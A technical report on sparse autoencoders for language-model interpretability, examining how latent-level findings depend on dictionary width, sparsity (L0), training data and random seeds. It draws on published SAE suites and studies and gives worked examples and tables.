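# How far results from sparse autoencoders generalise

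## What a sparse autoencoder is and what its results refer to

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes the numbers that the larger network computes for a piece of text and rewrites them as a combination of a few components from a list of thousands or millions. Many of the components seem to correspond to recognisable concepts, such as apostrophes, court cases or Brexit. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer neural networks, use these components to describe what a model represents, detect unwanted content and steer the model's behaviour.

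Every SAE study involves choosing a model and a layer, the number of components, the text for training and the prompts for testing, and a result under one set of choices may not hold under another. This matters most for negative results. If a study finds no component that controls a behaviour, the reason may be something about the model, or it may only be the particular SAE and small set of prompts used.

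### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, each activation has 4,096 entries. SAE studies most often use activations from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, though some use the output of a single sublayer.

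Reading an activation one entry, or neuron, at a time works badly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond in several unrelated contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found that the residual stream entry that best tracked apostrophes in a small model carried different information at different activation strengths.

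The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, from work by Elhage and others in 2022. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. A network can represent more properties than that, each with its own direction, but the directions will overlap, so each property will register faintly as some of the others. This interference does little harm as long as few of the properties are present at once.

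*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) lists the assumptions behind the superposition hypothesis: an activation is a sum of independent parts, each part has a fixed direction and a length that gives its strength, only a few parts are present at a time, and there are more parts than dimensions. The paper also cites counterexamples to the hypothesis. An SAE may miss or split up anything a model represents in some other form. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) still introduces superposition as "a hypothesised cause" of polysemanticity.

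In this report, a feature is a property that the network itself represents, whether or not any SAE has found it. A latent is one unit of an SAE, and is at best a candidate for a feature. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) adopted the word "latent" in *Gemma Scope* to avoid confusing the two, but many papers still use "feature" for both, so "feature 6159" in a paper usually means "latent 6159".

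### The equations

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation *x* with *n* entries into *M* latent values, where *M* is usually much larger than *n*. The decoder turns the latent values back into an approximation of the activation:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Each row of *W*<sub>enc</sub> belongs to one latent and, with that latent's bias, determines when the latent fires. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is one latent's decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its value. The latents together form the dictionary, and *M* is its size, or width. The function σ sets most latent values to zero.

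Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty *S* on latent activity, with a weight λ that the researcher sets. Without the penalty, a wide SAE could reproduce its input while hundreds of latents fired on every token, and nobody could interpret the result.

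The common versions differ in how they enforce sparsity. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the remaining ones (an L1 penalty). A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest values for each token, zeroes the rest and needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, zeroes values below it and penalises the number of latents that fire. L0 is the average number of latents that fire per token. In Llama Scope it is about 50, out of 32,000 or 128,000 latents.

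### An example by hand

In a small example, activations have two entries and the dictionary has three latents, with decoder directions *d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (0, 1) and *d*₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, and all biases are zero. For the activation *x* = (3, 4), the encoder computes 3 for latent 1, 4 for latent 2, and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for latent 3.

A plain ReLU keeps all three latents. The reconstruction is 3*d*₁ + 4*d*₂ + 5*d*₃ = (6, 8), twice the true activation, with a squared error of 25. TopK with *k* = 1 keeps only latent 3 and reconstructs the activation exactly as 5*d*₃ = (3, 4). JumpReLU with a threshold of 4.5 gives the same result. A bias of −4 on every latent would make the ReLU version set latents 1 and 2 to zero, but it would also cut latent 3 from 5 to 1 and leave a reconstruction of (0.6, 0.8). TopK and JumpReLU avoid this problem because they can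 set some latents to zero without shrinking the ones they keep.

The sum 3*d*₁ + 4*d*₂ is also an exact reconstruction. With λ = 0.1, its L1 penalty is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, compared with 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for latent 3 alone. If the penalty counts active latents instead, it is 0.2 for the sum and 0.1 for latent 3. The loss is lower with latent 3 alone under either penalty.

Suppose the model has two features, "French" along *d*₁ and "legal" along *d*₂, and the token comes from a French contract. Only latent 3 is active, and a researcher would label it "French legal text". The "French" latent is inactive even though the token is French, an example of what the literature calls feature absorption. The reconstruction is accurate and uses only one latent, but it doesn't separate the model's two features. It also depends on which latents the SAE has. If latent 3 were removed and *k* stayed at 1, the SAE would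 represent the same activation by latent 2 alone, as (0, 4), and lose 9/25, or 36%, of its squared length.

A low loss is weak evidence that latents match features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe the extreme case, in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation, but nobody would learn anything from it.

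Explained variance, the usual score for reconstruction, can be misleadingly high when one direction dominates the activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B. At the layer they studied, about 99.9% of the variation in activations lies along a single direction, so an SAE that gets this direction right scores about 99.9% before it captures anything else. Theirs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Definitions of explained variance also differ. Lieberum and colleagues compare the SAE's error with the error from always guessing the average activation, whereas the formula in *Llama Scope* divides the error by the squared length of the activation, so percentages from the two suites are not directly comparable.

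A more telling check is to replace the true activation with the reconstruction as the model runs and measure how much worse the model predicts text. When Gao and colleagues did this in GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older measure that uses deletion of the whole activation as its baseline. Findings about latents concern only the part of the activation that the SAE reproduces, and the rest can affect the model's predictions considerably.

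### Four kinds of claim

Papers make four different claims about latents, sometimes in one sentence:

1. A latent fires on a concept.
2. The dictionary contains the concept.
3. The model uses the latent's direction.
4. Changing the latent changes the model's behaviour.

Evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

The encoder determines when a latent fires, and a latent may fire when its concept is absent or fail to fire when the concept is present. One latent that Cunningham and colleagues studied fires mostly on apostrophes and weakly on other punctuation, but it does not fire on all apostrophes. Other latents fire on those in "they'll" and "don't". Labels tend to hide such gaps. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an automated grader gave the label "stop" a high score. This is partly due to how researchers produce labels.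 He and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-4o the 20 contexts in which a latent fired most strongly, and they acknowledge that this may leave weaker firing unexamined. In a TopK SAE, a latent can also stay silent because *k* others were stronger on that token.

To say that a dictionary contains a concept is to say that one of its latents tracks the concept well. Gao and colleagues tested this with 61 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they fitted a one-variable classifier to every latent in turn and kept the best score. The test takes little compute, but they acknowledge that it assumes the chosen concepts are ones a model would naturally have. A failure to find a concept is primarily evidence about the dictionary, not the model. He and colleagues found a latent that fires exclusively on Brexit in a dictionary of 128,000 latents. In a dictionary of 32,000 for the same layer of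 the same model, the closest latent covered historical movements in general. This is a single case from one cluster of neighbouring latents, but it shows that a dictionary can lack a latent for a concept the model represents.

Showing that a model uses a latent's direction requires an intervention. The standard one is ablation, which removes the latent's contribution from the activation. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated their apostrophe latent, the model's prediction of "s" fell most, as one would expect if the model used that direction to continue "let's" or a possessive.

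Ablation can mislead, though. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds, then ranked latents by how much deleting each one harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. They suggest that several latents jointly reconstruct the one dominant direction while their other parts cancel out, so deleting one upsets the balance. The harm to predictions is real, but it comes from how a particular SAE split the reconstruction among its latents. Removing the dominant direction before training raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred across runs to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Two Gemma 2 models, where that direction is less dominant, had little of the problem even without this change.

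For anyone who wants to control a model, the most important claim is that changing a latent changes the model's behaviour. The usual test is steering, which replaces the activation *h* with *h* + α*d*, where *d* is the latent's decoder direction and α is positive to strengthen the latent or negative to suppress it. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives two examples. In one, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, and suppressing a strongly active Chinese-language latent removed the Chinese. In the other, strengthening a classical-Chinese latent made the model continue a modern story in classical style. These examples show that steering can work, but they were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often it works or what else it changes.

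Successful steering does not show that the model uses a direction either, because a large enough push along a direction may change the output even if the model never relies on it without intervention. Researchers usually label a latent from the texts that activate its encoder, but steering acts through its decoder, so the label is a guess about the effect of steering until someone measures it. Cunningham and colleagues made the encoder and decoder share one set of weights, but most later SAEs let them differ.

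### What a claim depends on

An experiment from the same 2023 paper shows how much a complete claim has to specify. The model had to finish sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the right answer is Bob. The team recorded the latent values on a version with Vanessa in Bob's place. They then set selected latents to those values on the original sentence and measured how close the model's output came to its output for Vanessa. Getting equally close took fewer and smaller edits with their latents than with the components from principal component analysis, a standard statistical decomposition.

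The result holds for the residual stream at layer 11 of Pythia-410M, with dictionaries trained on about 7 million activations from the first 10,000 documents of a text collection called the Pile. It applies to sentences of this one type, this swap of latent values, and this measure of distance between outputs.

Each of those conditions can change the answer. In the same paper, latents had higher automated interpretability scores than other decompositions, but the advantage shrank in deeper layers and nearly vanished in the last one. The dictionary can differ even between training runs. Delisle and Tan cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which two runs on the same data from Llama-3-8B, differing only in their random start, shared about 30% of their latents. A latent's number therefore identifies it only within one exact SAE, with a particular width, sparsity setting and layer. Prompts matter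 because a latent that seems to respond to apostrophes when tested on possessives will seem broken when tested on "don't".

A claim that a latent fires on a concept, or that a dictionary contains that concept, needs to specify the model, layer, dictionary and prompts. A claim about use or control also needs to specify the intervention and the measured outcome, including how strongly and at which tokens the researchers intervened, and whether they looked at the probability of one next word or at whole answers. For example, "Feature X does not control refusal" leaves out all of these details.

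### The public dictionaries

Training a full set of SAEs takes a lot of compute and storage. Gemma Scope used more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, and Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes of activations to train it. Most studies therefore use a downloaded dictionary, which reflects the choices of whoever trained it. The table lists those choices for the four main suites, as reported by their makers: Lieberum and colleagues, He and colleagues, the Qwen Team, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*.

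| Suite | Models | Width | Training tokens per SAE | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, some layers of 27B; mostly base models | 16K to 1M | 4 billion at 16K, 16 billion at 1M, 8 billion at all other widths | Same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining text (not public); for the instruction-tuned 9B model, the same documents in chat format |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M to 27B, base and instruction-tuned | 16K and 256K at every layer; also 64K and 1M at four layers, 1M for the residual stream only | Not stated in the main text | Same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text (not public); for instruction-tuned models, further training on Gemma's replies to prompts from two open chat datasets |
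| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B, base | 32K and 128K | Not stated | SlimPajama (public), documents cut to 1,024 tokens |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, all base except Qwen3.5-27B | 32K to 128K | Not stated in the account of training | In-house pretraining data, composition not disclosed |

Only Gemma Scope comes with token counts, so users of the other three cannot tell from these reports how much training data there was per latent. Only Llama Scope was trained on text that anyone can download and search, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also lists the data for the three besides Llama Scope as proprietary. That paper presents a further set of SAEs, for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. These SAEs were trained on the open FineWeb-Edu dataset so that others can reproduce them. The "Models" column matters as much as the training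 text for a study of how chat models behave. Llama Scope and nearly all of Qwen-Scope come from base models, which were not trained as assistants, so anyone who applies them to a chat model has to show that the latents still describe it.

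## Choosing a dictionary size and testing whether the result depends on it

The width of a dictionary limits how many concepts can have their own latent. Brexit, for example, had one in the larger Llama Scope dictionary but not in the smaller one. Width also changes the latents for a concept, because a wide dictionary often divides the same activations differently from a narrow one.

### How common a concept must be to get a latent

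The idea that a concept has to reach a certain frequency before it gets a latent comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. Latents that did not fire once in a sample of 10 million tokens were counted as dead. These made up about 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live latents.

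To see whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, the team gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude described what each one fires on, and a human rater judged whether any description singled out the concept. Larger dictionaries covered more concepts, but even the largest had latents for only about 60% of London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them.

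Templeton and colleagues then took 100 to 200 single-word concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables) and counted how often each word appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The three curves relating a concept's frequency to its chance of having a latent nearly coincided when rescaled by the number of live latents. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live latents to have a 50% chance of getting its own.

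The first three rows of the table apply this rule to the dictionaries in the study, where the observed thresholds were slightly lower than the values shown. The last three rows apply it to widths common among public dictionaries, on the generous assumption that no latents are dead.

| Latents | Live latents | Occurrences per million tokens for an even chance of a latent | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
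| 33,554,432 | about 12 million | 0.08 | within the tested range |
| 4,194,304 | about 2.7 million | 0.4 | within the tested range |
| 1,048,576 | about 1 million | 1 | within the tested range |
| 262,144 | 262,144 | 4 | extrapolation |
| 65,536 | 65,536 | 15 | extrapolation |
| 16,384 | 16,384 | 61 | extrapolation |

By this estimate, a dictionary of 16,384 latents is likely to have a dedicated latent only for concepts that occur at least once in 16,384 tokens, or roughly every 12,000 words of English. A concept that occurs twice per million tokens is about 30 times too rare for that dictionary and still too rare for one of 262,144 latents. A researcher looking for a latent for this concept should expect to find none at either size, whether or not the model represents the concept.

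The extrapolation gives an order of magnitude at best. A width of 16,384 is 64 times smaller than the smallest dictionary in the study, and the data cover one layer of one model, one type of SAE and mostly concrete nouns. Nobody can measure the frequency of a concept such as "refusing a request" or "flattering the user" by searching for a word. The Claude dictionaries were also trained on text very similar to the model's own training text, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell in which of the two a concept's frequency matters.

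A reconstruction can contain information about a concept even if no single latent represents it. In an example from the same paper, a latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Testing latents one at a time would miss that pair.

### The scaling laws of 2024

Gao and colleagues measured in the same year how reconstruction improves with width. They trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the error that remains after training to convergence, with *M* latents of which *k* fire on each token:

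$$L(M,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,M^{-0.017-0.042\ln k} + e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

The error is expressed as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. Only the first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, because the second does not depend on *M*. For *k* = 32, the formula gives an error of about 0.51 at 16,384 latents and 0.36 at 1,048,576, and the second term accounts for 0.20 of the error at both sizes. Raising *k* to 128 at the smaller size lowers the error from 0.51 to about 0.43, roughly half the gain from a dictionary 64 times as large. Gao and colleagues suggest that the second term may come from noise or from another kind of structure in the activations.

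They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error at the same *k*. A dictionary size that works for a 2-billion-parameter model may therefore capture less of a 27-billion-parameter one. Larger dictionaries also took more tokens to train to convergence. For GPT-4, the number of tokens grew roughly as *M* to the power 0.65, where *M* is the number of latents. Going from 16,384 to 262,144 latents, a factor of 16, would take about six times as many tokens.

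The nominal width can be misleading when many latents are dead. Gao and colleagues kept the dead share to 7% in their dictionary of 16 million latents by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. Without such measures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests. Their dictionary had half as many latents as Anthropic's largest but more live ones, about 15 million compared with 12 million.

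Wider dictionaries also did better on most of the measures of latent quality, such as how well the best single latent predicted a known concept. A higher L0 made latents harder to explain as simple patterns of tokens, but it improved the prediction of known concepts up to a point. Because the latents themselves change with width, these results don't justify using the widest available dictionary to study particular latents, although the natural conclusion in 2024 was to use it if it had enough training data.

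### Splitting and absorption

The Claude dictionaries contain a clear case of feature splitting. The dictionary of 1 million latents has one latent for San Francisco, the dictionary of 4 million has two in its place, and the dictionary of 34 million has eleven narrower ones. Ablating "the San Francisco latent" removes the whole topic in the first dictionary but perhaps only a small part of it in the third.

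In feature absorption, a general latent survives but has gaps, like the "French" latent in the earlier worked example. Chanin and colleagues described the standard example in 2024, and Dorrell (2026) also discusses it in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*. A latent fires on words that start with S but not on "short", because another latent specific to "short" covers that word.

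Neither effect shows that the model lacks the general concept. Dorrell derives both from the loss function, for the standard setup with an L1 penalty and decoder directions of length one. The derivation asks which pairs of latents can exist in a dictionary that no small change would improve. Let *f*<sub>j</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) be the value of latent *j* on data point *i*, let *μ*<sub>j</sub> be its average value, and let cos *θ*<sub>dj</sub> be the cosine of the angle between the decoder directions of latents *d* and *j*. For latents that are each silent on some of the data, the condition on every latent *d* becomes:

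$$-(\cos\theta_{d1},\dots,\cos\theta_{dM}) \in \mathrm{conv}\left\{\left(\frac{f_1(x_i)}{\mu_1}-1,\dots,\frac{f_M(x_i)}{\mu_M}-1\right) : f_d(x_i)=0\right\}$$

Here "conv" is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the points in the braces. The angles between latent *d* and the other latents must fit within the range of values that the others take on all the data where *d* is inactive.

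Two unrelated latents pass this test easily. When "French" is inactive, "legal" is sometimes inactive too, which gives a value of −1, and sometimes strongly active, which gives a value well above 1. The range of these values therefore includes every possible cosine, so the two latents' directions can be at any angle to each other.

A "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent do not meet the condition, because every labrador is a dog. Whenever "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is inactive too, so the range shrinks to the single value −1. The condition then requires −cos *θ* = −1, which is true only if both latents have the same direction and are therefore the same latent.

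A short calculation shows why the loss falls when such a pair changes. Suppose that on a text about a labrador, "dog" has value *p*, "labrador" has value *q*, and the cosine between their directions is *c*. The sum of their contributions stays the same if a little of the "dog" direction moves into the "labrador" latent:

$$p\,d_{dog} + q\,d_{lab} = (p-\varepsilon q)\,d_{dog} + q\,(d_{lab}+\varepsilon\,d_{dog})$$

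The new "labrador" direction has a length of about 1 + *εc*, and after rescaling it to length one the latent's value is about *q*(1 + *εc*). Total activity, which determines the L1 penalty, changes by −*εq*(1 − *c*). This is negative unless the directions already coincide, so moving more of "dog" into "labrador" always lowers the loss. This works only because "dog" is active on every labrador text. If "labrador" ever fired without "dog", the new value for "dog" would have to be negative, which an SAE does not allow.

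The dictionary can avoid the unstable arrangement in two ways. With splitting, it has one latent per breed and none for dogs in general. With absorption, it keeps a "dog" latent that doesn't activate on labradors. Both produce mutually exclusive categories, which Dorrell shows are stable at any angle if each is inactive on at least half of the data.

If a narrow dictionary has no "labrador" latent but has a "dog" latent that is active on all labradors, the optimal dictionary puts some of the labrador direction into "dog" instead of leaving all of it in the reconstruction error. Two dictionaries may therefore have latents labelled "dog" with different directions, and steering with one may not have the same effect as steering with the other.

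Splitting has no natural end in this theory. A single latent pointing straight at an activation always needs less total activity to reproduce it than two latents with different directions. In the earlier example of the French contract, one latent needed 5 to reproduce the activation (3, 4), while two needed 7. With unlimited latents, the loss is therefore lowest when each data point has its own, although points on the same ray from the SAE's bias can share a latent and points very close to the bias need none. The proof covers dictionaries with at least *N*(*N* + 1)/2 latents for *N* data points, or about 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> latents for 4 billion tokens. Dorrell calls this regime unrealistic, but the result still means that a researcher cannot defend a width as the point at which the dictionary has found all the real features and stops dividing them.

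Dorrell checked the condition on an existing SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. None of the 14 million pairs among about 3,700 sufficiently active latents violated it on text like the SAE's training data. This supports the theory for SAEs with an L1 penalty, but the derivation does not account for the encoders used in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can satisfy it and still describe the model poorly.

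### New latents and compound latents

A larger dictionary also has latents for things that the smaller one left out. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, introduced a method called stitching to tell these apart from latents that only rearrange what was already there. They add a latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the combined dictionary is representing the same thing twice, and the latent can replace its counterparts in the smaller one.

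Testing every combination would take too much computation, so the cosine between decoder directions served as a shortcut. On GPT-2 small, a latent counted as novel if its closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary (43%) were novel compared with a dictionary of 768. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary have a cosine of only about 0.3. On text where this latent fires, the smaller dictionary's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the increase in the larger one, so the smaller dictionary captures less of what the model represents there.

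Other latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents from a smaller one, which would not be expected if single latents were splitting into narrower ones. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of coloured shapes. A small dictionary can describe three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which fire for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so only the "blue square" latent fires. This description is sparser, but the dictionary no longer has a latent for blue.

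To test whether real latents are compounds of this kind, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The first had 49,152 latents and the second had 2,304, of which about four were active for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

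These results show that many latents have meaningful parts. They are weaker evidence that the parts are more basic to the model, since the second SAE is also trained for sparsity and will produce a sparse breakdown of whatever it is given. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Leask and colleagues tested two small models and no very large dictionaries, and do not offer a rule for the right width. They advise trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

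### Whether general latents come back, and the role of L0

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) disagree with the view that latents change steadily as dictionaries grow. They assume that a model has a fixed set of basic features and prove that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. This order agrees with what Templeton and colleagues saw in Claude. The theory also predicts that a general latent lost to splitting will return in a large enough dictionary.

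They tested this on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the decoder directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match (cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary. Matching latents by when they fire instead gave 60% for one model and 66% for the other.

Their clearest example of a returning latent concerns the prefix "a". In a dictionary of 512 latents, one general latent fired on 88% to 100% of the examples with each of the prefixes "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the general latent still fired on every "ah" example but on only 24% to 39% of the examples with the other three prefixes, which now had their own latents. With 131,072 latents, a general latent again fired on at least 93% of the examples with each prefix, and each prefix also had its own latent.

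In this experiment, *k* also rose with dictionary size, from 32 to 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same *k* as the largest, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mostly from an L0 that is too low. They suspect this explains the eleven San Francisco latents, but they did not test it on Claude.

Part of the conflict with Dorrell comes from the loss function. Merging "dog" into "labrador" always lowers an L1 penalty, but a TopK SAE has no such penalty. If *k* is high enough for both latents to fire, moving some of "dog" into "labrador" changes neither the reconstruction nor the loss, so the general latent can survive. If *k* is too low, merging the two frees one of the *k* places for another latent. On both accounts, pressure towards sparsity produces splitting. It is still unclear whether a general latent reliably returns in large dictionaries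 for ordinary language models, since Peng and colleagues worked only with embeddings and name the residual stream as the next thing to test.

L0 therefore needs as much attention as width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argued in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) that an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features. Peng and colleagues credit Chanin and co-workers with showing that a badly chosen L0 makes decoder directions overlap more than they should, and with proposing to tune L0 by looking for directions that are closer to perpendicular. In Peng and colleagues' own dictionaries, the typical cosine between latents for different "a" prefixes fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072. Because *k* also doubled, the drop cannot be attributed to width alone.

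A public dictionary with a low L0 gives short, readable lists of active latents, but some of those latents may mix several features because training limited the number of active latents. If every dictionary in a comparison has the same unsuitable L0, a result can look stable across widths and still be an artefact of that L0.

### Repeating the analysis at other widths and L0 values

No theory yet gives the right dictionary for a task, so the practical test is to repeat the analysis with different ones:

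1. Estimate how often the concept occurs in the dictionary's training text, and use at least one width that is large enough for it by the frequency rule. If no public dictionary is, say so before running the search.
2. Change width while keeping L0 nearly constant, then change L0 at one width. The two Gemma Scope dictionaries in the stitching study are a good pair for the first comparison: they have 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and their L0 values are 43 and 42.
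3. Match latents by decoder direction or by the tokens on which they fire, not by number. Allow one latent to match a group. The cutoff for a match depends on the dictionaries: Leask and colleagues used a cosine of 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma Scope.
4. Keep the prompts, the rule for selecting latents and the measured outcome the same, and report counts along with percentages.
5. Where several training runs at one width exist, compare those too. Runs that differ only in their random start already disagree on many latents, so some of the change between two widths may have nothing to do with width.

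The way a result changes across dictionaries can indicate the cause. If a latent in the larger dictionary has no close match in the smaller one, the smaller one probably lacked it, and a negative result there was uninformative. If a single latent has a strong effect in a small dictionary but no single latent does in a large one, splitting is a likely explanation. Testing the matching latents as a group can check this. If the group has the effect, the behaviour depends on the same part of the activation in both dictionaries, and only the number of latents representing it has changed. A result that changes with L0 but not with width suggests that the sparsity limit is mixing or dividing concepts.

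*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* makes such a comparison. The study fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks: tool calling, refusing harmful requests, arithmetic word problems and judging whether one sentence follows from another. It then extracted the main directions in which fine-tuning had shifted the activations, pushed the original model's activations along each one, and recorded which SAE latents switched on or off. For each direction that caused an unusual number of switches, it kept the ten latents that switched most often. A language model sorted these latents into seven categories based on their descriptions. One category, "collateral", was for latents with no apparent connection to the fine-tuning, such as those for random trivia.

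The author ran this with Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries of three widths. At layer 22, the share of collateral latents was as follows:

| Fine-tuning task | 16k | 65k | 262k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 13 of 50 (26.0%) | 6 of 50 (12.0%) |
| Refusing harmful requests | 4 of 10 (40%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Arithmetic word problems | 11 of 30 (36.7%) | 10 of 30 (33.3%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
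| Sentence inference | 3 of 10 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

Over two fifths of the latents most disturbed by tool-calling training were unrelated to the task in the smallest dictionary, compared with about one in eight in the largest, although the model, fine-tuning and text were the same. The study's explanation is that small dictionaries group unrelated concepts together and larger ones separate them. This is plausible but not established, because the share did not fall for sentence inference, and at layer 7 it rose from 30% to 50% for arithmetic. The counts are also small, so the drop for tool calling, from 13 to 6 out of 50, could be chance. Any statement about how much collateral change fine-tuning causes needs to include the dictionary size.

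At all three widths, training the model to refuse harmful requests affected the early layer more than the late one, with 30 switched latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. In the largest dictionary, no other task had more switched latents at layer 7 than at layer 22. The refusal result may have held across widths because it does not depend on how the dictionary divides up concepts or how each latent is labelled.

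Still, the agreement is less impressive than the three identical pairs of numbers make it look. The analysis kept ten latents per unusual direction, so the counts 30 and 10 represent three directions and one, and could only have changed in steps of ten. The author found those directions in the raw activations and used the SAE only to decide which ones were unusual, so much of the result was bound to be the same at every width. All nine dictionaries also had the medium L0 setting, so the study doesn't show whether either result would hold at a different L0.

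## Judging whether the dictionary was trained on enough data

Two dictionaries with the same width and L0 can still differ because one was trained on more data or because they started from different random weights. "Enough data" can mean enough for a dictionary to perform as well as one trained on more, or enough for it to contain the same latents. An SAE trained on a hundredth of the data can perform nearly as well as one trained on all of it while sharing very few latents with it.

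### From 5 million to 500 million tokens

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5 million, 25 million, 50 million and 500 million activations and compared the smaller runs with the largest. For the smaller runs, they passed a stream of web text through the model and kept a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations. They trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, with dictionary widths of 16,384 and 65,536 (only the larger for Qwen). They tested four types of SAE: ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. The Matryoshka version also trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the rest.

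Reconstruction came close to the reference with little training data. Across the four BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma, the share of the model's loss that the reconstruction recovered averaged 98.3% at 5 million tokens, 98.9% at 50 million and 99.0% at 500 million. The differences look small because the percentages are measured against deleting the whole activation. But the unrecovered share fell from 1.7% to 1.0%, so 5 million tokens were not quite enough even for reconstruction.

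Comparing latents is harder because an SAE's latents have no natural order. Ghosh and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with exactly one latent in the other to maximise the total cosine similarity. They did this once with encoder directions and once with decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and both cosines exceed 0.7. The table shows the percentage of latents that each smaller run shared with the 500-million-token run.

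| Model | SAE type | 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

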